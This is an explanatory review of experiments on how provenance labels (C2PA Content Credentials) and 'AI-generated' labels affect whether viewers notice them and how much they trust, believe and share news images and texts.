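# How provenance labels and "AI-generated" labels affect viewers' trust: the experimental evidence

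## What the labels show and whether viewers notice them

Provenance labels and AI labels are short notices attached to pictures, videos and texts. A provenance label gives an item's origin and editing history, whether or not anyone used AI. An AI label marks an item made or altered with AI. Platforms and publishers have adopted both in response to realistic synthetic media.

The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) is a coalition that Adobe founded in 2019 to promote provenance records for media. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the open technical standard for those records, now at version 2.4. Content Credentials is the public name for C2PA records and for the icon and panel that display them. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares a record to a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file. A camera, an editing program or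 an AI generator attaches the packet and signs it digitally, and other software can check whether anyone has changed it. The record covers only the file's history, so a genuine photograph of a staged scene can carry a valid one. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports that more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates support the standard. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026.

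C2PA's user-experience guidance recommends four levels of display, because a full provenance record would overwhelm most viewers. Level 1 is a small icon or line of text showing that a record exists and whether it passed validation. Viewers who miss it are unlikely to reach the other levels. Level 2 briefly summarizes who signed the record, when they signed it and how the item was first created. Level 3 shows the full history, including edits and source files. Level 4 gives journalists, forensic experts and lawyers all the technical data, usually in a separate tool.

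Labels also differ in the information they give. A provenance label shows an item's history, for example that a news agency signed a photograph and later cropped it. A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how someone made the item. A harm label, such as "Manipulated", warns that the item may deceive viewers. Studies often do not test such differences separately. The 2026 systematic review *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* lists only ten studies of AI disclosure in news, and these often varied the named author along with the label.

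"Trust" also covers several different judgments. If a news site publishes a photograph of a flooded street with a caption blaming a burst dam, perceived authenticity is how far a viewer thinks the photograph is real, or that the flood took place. Perceived accuracy is how far the viewer believes the claim about the dam, and source trust is how far the viewer trusts the site. One can fall without the others. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) asked about the image and the claim separately, and found that warning labels lowered the image's credibility by 0.34 SD and belief in the claim by 0.25 SD.

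SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around their average. Researchers divide effects by it so they can compare results from a five-point scale with results from a seven-point one. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.34 SD means that about 63% of the unlabelled group rated the image higher than the average person who saw a label. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 SD a small effect.

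### How many readers register a label

The effects of a label depend on viewers noticing it, and the plainest test of whether they do comes from Germany. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 adults one of three short nutrition texts written by ChatGPT. For 383 of them, a sentence directly under the text read: "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The others were given no source. Everyone then rated the text, drafted a WhatsApp message to a friend about it, and was asked whether the text had mentioned who wrote it.

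Only 41.5% of the labelled group (159 people) reported a source, and even that overstates how many noticed the label. Of those, 135 could name ChatGPT or an AI, which is 35% of the labelled group. Most of the other 24 typed nonsense, left the box empty or couldn't remember. In the group shown no source, 7% reported one anyway. The texts were short, with the longest running to 190 words, and every participant had passed two attention checks.

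The question measures memory, so some people may have read the line and forgotten it while rating the text or writing to their friend. König and colleagues also point out that nobody had told participants the source would matter, though nobody tells visitors to a real website that either.

Readers with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to notice the label. Each extra year of education raised the odds of naming AI by 14%, and each extra correct answer on a nutrition quiz raised them by 15%. So the label mostly reached people who were probably better able to judge the text without it. Few people passed the information on. Of the 569 who wrote a usable message, 17 mentioned AI. About half of the 569 had seen no label, so the rate among those who had seen one could be as high as about 6%.

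König and colleagues found no significant effect of the label on trustworthiness, interest, understanding, or willingness to act on the advice or share it. The largest difference was a fall of 0.14 SD in trustworthiness, which could be due to chance. The label may still have reduced trust among people who noticed it, because the average also includes those who didn't. If 35% of people notice the label and it affects only them, a fall of 0.14 SD overall would mean a fall of 0.4 SD among them. König and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an overall effect of 0.2 SD. Under the same assumptions, the study could reliably detect only an effect of nearly 0.6 SD or more among people who noticed the label, which is a large effect to expect from a one-sentence label.

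Aware and unaware readers did not differ significantly in how trustworthy they found the text. Aware readers were less willing to share it (3.34 against 3.83 on a seven-point scale), but they also had more education and knew more about nutrition, so the gap may have little to do with the label.

### Larger labels and shorter ones

Small notices may go unread, so *Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025) tested a label that is hard to miss, in a study for the Dais, a Canadian policy institute. The 2,472 participants installed a browser extension that copied the first 50 posts of their Facebook feed, then scrolled through a reconstruction of it with two AI-generated posts added. Some people saw these two posts without a label, and some saw them with a small notice at the top. For the rest, a label covered each of the two posts completely until the user removed it.

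The small notice had no measurable effect. People who saw it were about as likely to recall the posts as people who saw no label, and equally likely to believe and share them. The full screen reduced the share who recalled seeing the post from 46% to 39% for one post and from 67% to 43% for the other. Yet people who got past the screen believed and shared the posts at about the usual rate. The screen kept some people from seeing the posts, but there is no sign that it informed anyone's judgement. However, people chose whether to lift the screen, and if those who did were more curious or more credulous than those who scrolled on, that could hide a real effect of the warning.

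Lockhart and Tessono also asked all participants how effectively the labelling had told them that the content was AI-generated. Of those who saw the full-screen label, 60% called it effective, compared with 39% of those who saw the small notice and 39% of those who saw no label. Some people rated a nonexistent label as effective, which suggests that the question is a poor measure. Still, the result is awkward for the platforms, because participants were no more likely to call the labelling effective with the small notice than with no label.

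A label's effect does not depend only on its size. Lockhart and Tessono describe an earlier experiment by Gruzd, Mai and Soares, in which 1,500 people saw false posts about the war in Ukraine. Warnings reduced engagement, and a footnote did about as well as a filter that blurred the post. Those warnings concerned false claims, however, and a reader who glances at such a warning probably has more reason to stop than one who glances at an "AI-generated" label.

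A label's wording may also affect how long viewers look at it. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 60 students, aged 15 to 18, at a high school in Henan, China, as they looked at news posts with AI-generated images. One group saw no label, another saw "Image is AI-generated", and a third saw a longer version, which added that the AI had learned from many images and asked the viewer to be careful. Students looked at the short label longer than the long one. Those who saw the short label also spent more time on the posts as a whole, about 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds without a label and 2.3 seconds with the long one.

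The evidence for shorter labels is thin. Chen and colleagues divided viewing time by the area of the label to compare labels of different sizes, so a longer label can score worse even if students look at it for just as long. The pattern reversed on a separate set of posts with replies from AI accounts, where students looked longer at the account's "AI social bots" label when hovering over it brought up a technical explanation. Only 54 questionnaires were usable, which leaves fewer than 20 students per group. Chen and colleagues report viewing times but not how many students noticed the label.

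The trust results show that students took in at least something from the labels. The short label lowered trust in the news posts, while the long one lowered willingness to share them. On replies from AI accounts, the short label raised trust. The students did a laboratory-style task on a monitor, with a label on every item, which is close to the most favourable setting for noticing labels.

### Four versions of one photograph

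In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested labels in conditions closer to ordinary reading. They showed 2,870 UK adults a real article about protests in California from *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics. Each person was randomly shown either the original news-agency photograph, with or without its credit line, or a closely matched image from OpenAI's DALL·E, with or without a line stating that it was AI-generated. Participants knew while reading that they could later sign up for the site's weekly newsletter. After deciding whether to sign up, they answered yes or no to whether the image was AI-generated, then rated the outlet's accuracy, trustworthiness and quality.

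| Picture shown | Said it was AI | Right about its origin | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 52.8% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, credit line | 42.9% | 57.1% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, AI label | 51.6% | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Altogether 1,488 people, or 52%, were right about the origin of the picture they had seen, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Participants had no "unsure" option, so many of the 47% who called an unlabelled real photograph AI were presumably guessing. That is unsurprising for the unlabelled pictures, since Adena and colleagues had made the two images as alike as they could. But 48% of the people shown the labelled AI image also got it wrong, even though the answer was printed beneath it.

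By a rough calculation, about 11% of the people shown the label read and remembered it. The share who answered "AI" was 45.8% without the label and 51.6% with it. The calculation assumes that everyone who read and remembered the label answered "AI", and that everyone else answered like the people who saw the same image without a label. The margin of error runs from almost nobody to about a fifth, but even the upper end is well below the 35% in the German experiment. A caption under a photograph may be easier to skip than a sentence at the end of a text.

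Adena and colleagues argue that inattention was not the cause, because people spent more than 90 seconds on the article page in every group. That shows they read the article, but they could have done so without looking at the small print under the picture.

On average, neither the type of picture nor the label changed demand for the newsletter, but demand differed substantially with what people believed about the picture. Among those who saw the real photograph without its credit, 41% of the people who thought it was real asked for the newsletter, compared with 31% of those who thought it was AI-generated. For the unlabelled AI image, the figures were 42% and 31%. People who thought the picture was real also rated the outlet higher, by roughly 0.6 to 0.75 SD depending on the version. Adena and colleagues put the penalty for a picture thought to be AI-generated at about 10 percentage points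 in both demand and perceived quality, and it applied to the outlet even when the photograph was authentic.

The paper also describes AI images as raising demand when they go unnoticed. That interpretation comes from comparing people who mistook the AI image for a real photograph with people who mistook the photograph for AI, so the two groups also differed in whether they believed their picture was real. Among people who thought their picture was real, sign-ups were practically the same whichever picture they had seen. In these data, sign-ups were lower when people suspected AI, but unnoticed AI images did not raise them.

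The same figures explain why the label had no detectable effect on average demand. Demand was 31% among readers who thought the picture was AI and 41% among the rest. The AI label raised the share who thought it was AI by about 6 points, which would lower overall demand by only 0.6 of a point. The experiment could rule out only effects larger than about 5.5 to 7.8 points. Even a label that convinced every reader would have cut demand by around 5 points, which the experiment might have missed. A publisher who plans to make AI labels more prominent therefore can't take reassurance from the null result on sign-ups.

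The gap between people who believed the picture was real and those who doubted it is weaker evidence than the comparison of labels, because Adena and colleagues randomised the pictures and the labels but could not randomise beliefs. If someone already distrusts the news, that distrust may lead them to both suspect the photograph and turn down the newsletter. The order of the questions also makes the gap harder to interpret. People decided on the newsletter before they judged the picture, and they rated the outlet right after judging it, when those who had said "AI" might have wanted to sound consistent.

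Adena and colleagues try to avoid this problem with an instrumental-variable estimate, which uses only the variation in people's beliefs caused by the randomised labels. The estimate is inconclusive for demand and shows a fall of 1.3 to 1.4 SD in perceived quality, about twice the raw gap. But the labels shifted beliefs so little that the instrument is weak by the usual rule of thumb. The estimate is also valid only if an AI label affects opinion of the outlet solely by changing beliefs about the picture, and a reader might instead think better of an outlet for its candour. The randomised comparison is safer to rely on, and in it people rated the outlet significantly lower with the labelled AI image than with the credited photograph.

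### The Content Credentials icon

None of these experiments used the Content Credentials icon, which is harder to understand than a sentence in plain words. C2PA hopes the icon will become as recognisable as the copyright symbol. For now, it advises publishers to explain the icon in plain language beside AI-generated content, because most people will not know the standard. Its display guidance also asks for the level 1 mark to be unobtrusive, which makes it easy to overlook when few people recognise it.

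The closest available measure of how many viewers notice a provenance label comes from Norway, where newsrooms, technology companies and researchers are working to bring C2PA records into the country's media. Media Cluster Norway's *Increasing Trust With Media Provenance In Newsrooms* (2025) describes a test of a prototype icon that put the letter "i" inside the outline of the Content Credentials icon. Of 2,032 people, 60% did not notice the icon and 28% specifically identified it. When asked what it meant, 79% chose the answer that they could get more information about the content. When shown several designs, 64% preferred the "i" and only 3% preferred the official "CR" icon.

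Media Cluster Norway takes the 60% as a sign that the design is close to a good balance between visibility and distraction. That may be true for an editor who wants a clean page, but most readers don't notice the label and so don't learn from it where pictures come from. People in a user test also probably look harder than people reading the news normally do. The figures don't transfer directly to the official icon, which could be more or less noticeable than the "i", because a preference for the "i" only shows which design people like.

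Neither Media Cluster Norway nor C2PA's deployment guidance gives figures for how many visitors to live sites notice, recognise or click the icon. C2PA names LinkedIn and YouTube as platforms that display Content Credentials, but gives no figures for how often they do so when a picture carries a record. A screenshot, or an export through software that removes metadata, can also strip out the record before anyone sees it.

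In October 2026, the British government began a trial of these records. According to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, some official digital content would carry them for a few weeks so that the public, journalists and fact-checkers could confirm where it came from. They can check the records with free tools such as Adobe's Inspect. This takes more effort than clicking an icon, because viewers have to know that a record might exist and go to a separate website to look for it.

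## How showing an image's history changes trust in it

Most viewers overlook a small provenance label, so researchers studying how the record itself affects trust must make sure people see it. Two large experiments did this with displays modelled on C2PA's, and their main results conflict. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) found that seeing an image's history often lowered trust and sometimes led people to disbelieve truthful pictures. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) found that it raised trust in the outlets that showed it. Most of the conflict arises because the first experiment included fakes and damaged records, while the second used only genuine news pictures with complete records.

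### Normal, incomplete and invalid records

Feng and colleagues showed 595 adults in the US and UK nine posts in a mock Twitter feed. Participants rated on five-point scales how much they trusted each image to give reliable information and how much they agreed with a claim about it, for example that a photograph showed trucks on an empty street in Myanmar. They then looked at a short picture guide to the new display and rated the same posts again, this time with an icon on each image that they could click to open a panel with the image's history. Most of the posts came from the archive of the fact-checking site Snopes, so the team knew the true story behind them and wrote the image histories to match.

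The records came in three states. A normal record has an unbroken chain of edits. An incomplete one is missing a step, usually because someone edited the file with software that doesn't write C2PA records. In an invalid one, someone has tampered with the chain, and viewers should disregard everything before that point. A record's state doesn't show whether the picture is genuine. A fake can have a normal record if the forger's software logs every step, and a genuine photograph can have an incomplete one if a picture editor crops it in an old program. The team did not explain the states to participants, since platforms often introduce new labels without explaining them. About half the participants saw a feed with only normal records. The rest saw a mixed feed with five normal records, two incomplete and two invalid.

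To check whether belief moved towards the truth, the team calculated a correction score for each claim:

correction = |rating before − truth| − |rating after − truth|

The correction score assigns a truth value of 5 to a true claim and 1 to a false one. Suppose someone rates the Myanmar claim 4, then lowers the rating to 3 after seeing that the record is invalid. The claim is true, so the correction is |4 − 5| − |3 − 5| = 1 − 2 = −1, meaning this person has moved one point away from the truth. The same drop on a false claim would score +1. A label that made people doubt everything would therefore score well on false claims and badly on true ones.

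| Record shown | True claims: trust | True claims: belief | False claims: trust | False claims: belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, every record in the feed normal | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Normal, mixed feed | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

For true content, a normal record raised trust by 0.19 points in the mixed feeds, while the change of 0.05 points in the other feeds could be due to chance. An incomplete record cut trust by 0.53 points and an invalid one by 1.14, more than a quarter of the scale's range. However, each of these two falls was measured with a single news picture, an artist's rendering of immune cells for the incomplete record and the Myanmar photograph for the invalid one. The results might be quite different for other pictures.

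As intended, showing the history lowered viewers' trust in deceptive composites, which combine parts of separate images. The composites were a video of a dog apparently escaping from an alligator pit and a picture of Eric Trump holding a shovel backwards or, for British participants, of a dog fouling the steps of 10 Downing Street. Trust fell by 0.75 points for the video and 0.65 for the pictures, and belief in the claims fell by 0.92 and 0.82. Marking the composite pictures' records as incomplete made no detectable difference, probably because the panel already exposed the fakes by showing the original images. The experiment included only deceptive composites, so it can't show how viewers would treat a harmless one, such as a news photograph with an agency's logo added.

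### A sound record and a true picture

Feng and colleagues conclude that viewers confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content. Participants' comments support this. One wanted to replace "incomplete" with something more condemning, such as "unreliable source". Another praised the icon's change of colour for showing a possible problem with the image, but the change indicated a problem with the record.

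The same confusion can make people trust a false claim more. One post showed a genuine photograph of a meteor passing a volcano, with a caption falsely claiming that the meteor had fallen in. Its record was always normal. The paper gives no separate result for this post, but the averages allow an estimate. In the mixed feeds, the only false items with normal records were this photograph and the dog video, and trust in the two fell by 0.15 points on average. If trust in the video fell by about 0.75 points in those feeds, as it did across all feeds, trust in the meteor photograph must have risen by about 0.45. The same calculation gives a rise of about 0.4 in belief that the meteor hit the volcano. The record confirmed where the photograph came from, and people apparently took that as support for the caption.

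An intact record can also be less secure than it looks. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that C2PA is defining security levels for the certificates used to sign records, but that there is no guidance yet on how to show these levels to viewers. A record from a well-protected camera may therefore look the same as one from a program that is easy to compromise.

The loss of trust caused by invalid records may have been partly justified. Tampering with a record gives viewers some grounds for suspicion, as Feng and colleagues accept. But records can also be invalid for other reasons. Under C2PA's current guidance, a record signed without a trusted timestamp becomes invalid when the signer's certificate expires, so a genuine photograph could acquire a warning just because of its age. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the specifications guarantee only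 the detection of tampering with the record and of changes to certain parts of the file. They do not guarantee that two programs following the standard will agree on whether a record is valid, so the same photograph might carry a warning in one app and none in another. Because invalid records reduce trust so much, anyone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph also has a reason to damage its record.

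Many participants asked for traffic-light colours, with green for trustworthy and red for untrustworthy. Feng and colleagues advise against this, because viewers would think a red icon meant the picture was fake, when it would mean the record was faulty. They suggest leaving colour out of early versions until people understand the difference. C2PA now describes a record's status as well-formed, valid and trusted, and tells designers not to make definitive claims about authenticity. The word "trusted" could still mislead, because it refers to the signer's certificate but viewers may apply it to the picture.

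Changing the name or look of the icon made little difference. People said they understood the display equally well whether it was called "Content Credentials", "Content Attribution", "Content History" or "Content Provenance". The team also compared an icon alone, an icon with a name, and an icon with a name and a further detail such as the signer. Trust, belief and correction were much the same for all three, though the difference in self-rated understanding was close to significant (p = 0.05). These results are weak evidence about which version people would notice on a real site, because the survey scrolled to each post and highlighted it.

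### How far to rely on the before-and-after changes

The main weakness of the experiment is that no group rated the plain feed twice. People may change their answers just because they are asked again or have guessed what the researchers are looking for. The comparisons between feeds are stronger evidence, because the team assigned people to feeds at random and can compare ratings of the same picture with different records. In those comparisons, the incomplete record lowered trust in the immune-cell picture by 0.48 points, and the invalid record lowered trust in the Myanmar photograph by 1.13 points.

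These figures are almost identical to the before-and-after changes, so people who saw the two pictures with normal records must have barely changed their ratings. This suggests that rating a true picture twice has little effect by itself. The same check isn't possible for the falls for the composites, because everyone saw the composites' history in the second round.

C2PA funded the study, and its authors included staff of Adobe and the BBC, which both support the standard. They had an interest in a favourable result, so bias is unlikely to explain the finding that showing an image's history could reduce trust in honest pictures.

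### Four levels of detail on news pictures

Trattner and colleagues tested 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway in October and November 2024. Each person saw six previews of news articles, mostly about business and the economy. Three came from an outlet with high public trust and three from a less trusted one: BBC News and The Sun in the UK, NRK and ABC Nyheter in Norway, CBS News and HuffPost in the US. The team varied what appeared beneath the pictures. Some people saw nothing, some saw only the Content Credentials logo, and some saw source details such as the photographer, date and place. The rest saw a full panel that also described how the newsroom had verified and edited the picture.

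After each set of three articles, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they generally trust information from the outlet. Without a label, the average was 3.91 on a seven-point scale. The logo alone added 0.13 points overall but had no effect in the US. Source details added 0.29 points and the full panel added 0.50. The gains over each person's rating at the start of the survey were similar, at 0.10, 0.31 and 0.48, so initial differences between the groups don't explain the result.

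Less trusted outlets gained slightly more, by about 0.05 points for each step up in detail. Over three steps the difference is about 0.16 points, which is small compared with the gap of roughly one point between the two kinds of outlet, and the evidence for it is modest (p = 0.037). The team found no sign that the labels' effect depended on age, gender, politics or general trust in the media.

The study's design probably made the labels look more effective than they would be on a news site. The details were already open, so participants didn't have to notice an icon and click on it. The researchers also filled in any metadata an outlet hadn't published and used placeholder text for the edits, so participants saw more complete records than many real pictures would have.

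The order of the questions may matter even more. Before rating the outlet, participants answered seven questions about each of its three articles, including whether it was clear who had created the picture, when, and whether anyone had verified it. These questions could have lowered trust among people who saw no label by drawing their attention to the missing information, while reminding people who saw the full panel that the outlet had provided it. Part of the 0.50 may therefore come from the questionnaire, which real readers don't fill in.

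The study also can't show whether records help people tell genuine pictures from false ones, because every picture was genuine. A label that made people trust everything would have produced the same result. As with the earlier experiment, an interested party funded the study. Media Cluster Norway says its own C2PA project commissioned it.

### Where the two experiments agree

The two experiments' results for true content with an intact record are more alike than their headline findings. Because their scales differ in length, the changes below are percentages of the distance from the lowest answer to the highest. Feng and colleagues found that trust in true images rose by about 1% when every record in the feed was normal and by about 5% in the mixed feeds. Trattner and colleagues found that trust in the outlet rose by about 2% with the logo, 5% with source details and 8% with the full panel.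 Neither team found that an intact record reduced trust in true content, and most of the gains were small.

The two effects are only roughly similar in size, because one team measured trust in an image and the other measured trust in an outlet. Trattner and colleagues also asked whether an outlet's pictures were fair, accurate and unbiased, and the full panel raised that score by 0.77 points, or about 13% of the scale. This is much larger than the change in the Twitter-like feed, possibly because the panel was displayed openly, while people using the feed had to click to see the history. The order of the questions may also have contributed.

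Trust in a post also depends on the other records in the feed. The same posts with the same normal records gained 0.08 points more trust when they appeared among posts with incomplete and invalid records. A normal record may reassure viewers more when they can compare it with faulty ones.

### The BBC's studies and the amount of detail

The three-country experiment based its procedure on earlier in-house research at the BBC, which had found a weaker effect. In *Media Provenance*, Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people and surveyed 200. They describe the effect on trust as "primarily neutral", with some signs of an increase. Without provenance information, people trusted pictures from the public most, then stock images, then editorial pictures, but they trusted all three equally when the information was shown.

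Two BBC researchers reported a significant rise in trust among people who don't use the BBC and no change among existing users, whose trust was already high, according to *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*, Research Live's account of a conference talk. Trattner and colleagues, by contrast, found slightly larger gains in the credibility of images among people who already used the outlet. Neither pattern seems reliable enough to base plans on.

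The studies also disagree about how much detail helps. According to Media Cluster Norway's summary, the BBC found that a medium amount of information helped and a high amount added no further benefit, whereas the larger experiment found a further gain of about 0.2 points from the full panel. A survey of 200 people could easily miss a difference of that size. The full panel also included the newsroom's assurance that it had verified the picture, which is not part of the file's editing history and may account for some of the extra trust. The people the BBC interviewed were keen to know whether someone had verified an image, and ideally wanted an independent body to do it.

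Trattner and colleagues also cite a BBC study that they note was not peer reviewed. In it, Content Credentials increased trust among 83% of participants, and 96% found them useful. The 83% is hard to reconcile with a neutral effect unless participants were reporting their own trust. Bevan and colleagues describe a live trial on the BBC News website that collected this sort of feedback from readers who had interacted with the panel. If the figure came from that trial, it excludes everyone who ignored the label, and people who open a panel are probably more inclined to like it. The BBC team also shared the worry about traffic-light colours and tested colours only with caution.

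### A grade in place of a history

A summary of an image's history might be more useful than the history itself to people who want a quick answer. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues (2025) designed an "Image Trust Score" that converts the image's provenance record into a letter from A to E, like the Nutri-Score on food packaging. They tested it on 202 people in the UK and US, who chose articles from sets of four. One group saw no labels. For the other three groups, two articles in each set carried a label: a simplified C2PA label, the score in colour, or the score in black and white.

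All three image labels raised trust in the articles people chose, but none significantly raised trust in the images themselves. Average trust in the images ranged from 4.81 on a seven-point scale without a label to 5.20 with the coloured score. With only about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of that size. The question about articles was whether participants trusted the one they had just picked more than the other three, so it measured preference among the articles as much as trust in any of them.

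Participants preferred the score to the C2PA label and said it was easier to understand. Yet 44% of those who saw any label thought it showed how trustworthy the article was, and only 2% to 6%, depending on the label, clicked for an explanation. The true rate of misunderstanding may be higher because Forstner and colleagues counted "how trustworthy the image is" and "how much of the picture is real/fake" as correct answers, although a C2PA record can't establish either.

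Every score in the experiment was an A, so it didn't test how people would react to an E. Because the grade summarised the quality of the metadata, a well-documented fake could earn an A, and a genuine photograph could earn an E if its record had been lost. Trust in the Myanmar photograph fell by more than a point when its record appeared invalid, which suggests that a low grade could seriously reduce trust in a genuine picture.

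## What viewers take "AI-generated" and other wordings to mean

In 2023 Ziv Epstein, Cathy Fang, Antonio Arechar and David Rand tested nine possible terms for labeling AI-generated content on more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. According to Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, each person received one term, read descriptions of 20 types of content, and judged whether the term applied to each.

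People linked "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely to content made with AI. They linked "deepfake" and "manipulated" to content that might mislead, whether or not it was made with AI. "Edited", "synthetic" and "not real" fitted neither category well.

"AI-generated" and "manipulated" are therefore not interchangeable. A dragon drawn by an image generator deceives nobody, so calling it "manipulated" would wrongly suggest a trick. If someone pastes a politician into a crowd by hand, the picture is deceptive but not AI-generated. Adding "AI" before "manipulated" was enough to move the term from one category to the other. Translation can also change a term's meaning. Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, while speakers of English, Spanish and Portuguese associated it with automation.

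The survey measured which content people associated with each term, but it didn't show them any labelled pictures. People may know that "AI-generated" describes a method and still treat it as a warning.

### What each wording does to belief

Wittenberg and colleagues tested this in *Labeling AI-generated media online* with two experiments on 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One image appeared to show Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest in New York. Participants first said how likely they were to engage with the post. They then answered unrelated questions before rating their belief in the post's claim, so any effect on belief had to last through those questions.

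The first experiment, in October 2023, compared four labels with no label. "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 SD, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The difference between "Manipulated" and "AI-Generated" was statistically significant, but the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" was not. Each label also had its own line of explanation, and the one for "False" mentioned independent fact-checkers, so the differences may partly reflect the explanations rather than the labels themselves.

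The second experiment, two months later, varied two parts of the label independently in a 3 × 2 design. The process cue was either absent, "edited or digitally altered", or "generated using artificial intelligence". The harm cue was either absent or a warning that the image "could mislead people". This gave six versions of each post, including one with no label.

| Label in the second experiment | Belief in the claim (SD) | Credibility of the image (SD) |
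|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | about −0.23 | about −0.33 |
| Altered | about −0.17 | about −0.33 |
| Could mislead | about −0.21 | about −0.24 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Altered and could mislead | −0.28 | −0.39 |

Wittenberg and colleagues give the figures for the combined labels directly. The approximate figures follow from the average effects and interactions in the paper. An interaction is the difference between the effect of two cues together and the sum of their separate effects. For belief in the claim, the calculation for the AI cue and the harm cue is:

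combined effect = AI cue + harm cue + interaction = −0.23 − 0.21 + 0.10 = −0.34

If the cues had reinforced each other, the interaction would have been negative and the combined label would have lowered belief by more than 0.44 SD. The positive interaction for belief could be due to chance, but the interaction of 0.19 for image credibility was statistically significant. Adding "could mislead" to the AI label therefore lowered the image's credibility by only about 0.05 SD more. The most likely reason is that the two cues overlap. Someone who learns that AI made the picture of the arrest already has a good reason to doubt that the arrest happened, so the warning adds little.

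The second experiment also gives less reason to think that words about harm work better. "AI-generated" alone reduced belief about as much as "could mislead" did. Participants rated the AI label 0.21 SD more helpful than "could mislead" for telling whether the content was true or false, although the AI label doesn't mention truth. "Could mislead" may be too vague, whereas "Manipulated" and "False" in the first experiment were accusations.

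Every image in both experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief counted as an improvement. The results can't show whether viewers were using the label sensibly or just doubting anything that carried one. Some participants also said they missed the small banner at first, which probably made the average effects smaller.

### Why less belief did not mean less sharing

The "AI-Generated" label barely changed what people said they would do with a post. It lowered willingness to share by 0.04 SD in the first experiment and 0.07 SD in the second, and neither change was statistically significant. The effects on liking, commenting and looking for more information were even closer to zero. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all reduced sharing, liking and looking for more information.

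Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people engage with posts for reasons other than accuracy, such as entertainment. A picture of Joe Biden as a Buddhist may be just as funny to someone who knows it is fake. "False" and "Manipulated" also imply that sharing the post might do harm, while "AI-Generated" does not. This explanation about harm fits the pattern, but the experiments did not test it directly. In the second experiment, most labels had small effects on engagement, so the evidence for a contrast between kinds of wording comes mainly from the first.

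### The most trusted label was not the clearest

In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) varied the tone of a label's wording, its icon and colour, its position, and its amount of detail. They built ten labels this way and tested them on 911 people, including a group that saw no label. Each person rated eight images in social media posts, four real and four AI-generated or edited.

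The label modelled on Content Credentials, with the icon and a detailed description, scored highest for trust in the label itself, at 3.44 on a five-point scale. The next best label scored 3.35 and the lowest 3.00. The Content Credentials design also scored highest for trust in a platform that used it, at 3.32.

The Content Credentials design did less well at telling people that AI was involved, and Gamage and colleagues list it among the designs that performed poorly. The two best designs for this purpose both said "Made with AI" and raised belief that the images were AI-made by 0.42 and 0.45 SD compared with no label. Some participants didn't know what "CR" meant, and others thought there was too much to read. One suggested "fake" or "heavily edited" as words that people understand better than "credentials". Renaming the icon may not be enough, since Feng and colleagues found no difference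 in self-rated understanding between four names for it.

The top ranking for trust is also uncertain because the team removed people who answered a question about the label's content incorrectly. Only 62 people remained in the Content Credentials group, compared with 81 to 98 in each of the other nine labelled groups. If more people failed the check because the label was long, those who remained were unusually careful readers, who may also value detail more than most.

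A more basic problem is that each group saw its label on all eight images, including the four real ones, so half the labels were wrong. Some participants recognised pictures they knew were real. "Made with AI" is plainly false on a real photograph, but a description of edits is harder to disprove, which may explain part of the Content Credentials design's lead.

The word "deepfake" did badly, as expected from the 2023 survey. Participants complained that it did not tell them whether AI had made the image, and one thought a human could make a "deepfake". The paper calls the red "Deepfake content" label the least trusted, but that label ranks fifth of ten in the paper's own averages, at 3.20.

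More detail can make a label clearer without changing what people think of the picture. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which 105 university students saw six AI-generated images with labels of three lengths. The shortest label only identified the image as AI-generated. The middle one described the image and named the AI model, and the longest added a warning that the image might not represent real events accurately. On five-point scales, students rated the longest label 0.70 points clearer than the shortest and 0.55 points more trustworthy.

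Viewers found the images equally believable, likeable and shareable under all three labels. The subject of the image mattered more than the label, with pictures of mountains, animals and people rated 0.45 points more believable than pictures of protests, police and robot troops. Since every AI image had a label, the experiment can't show whether labelling itself reduced belief. It does suggest that a disclaimer about real events adds little once viewers have read "AI-generated", just as the "could mislead" warning added little in the larger study.

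### When "Made with AI" was too blunt

"Made with AI", the phrase that worked best in the ten-label experiment, had already drawn complaints on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, announced the label in April 2024 for photos created with AI tools. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* reports that within months users objected to its appearing on pictures with trivial edits, such as an extended background.

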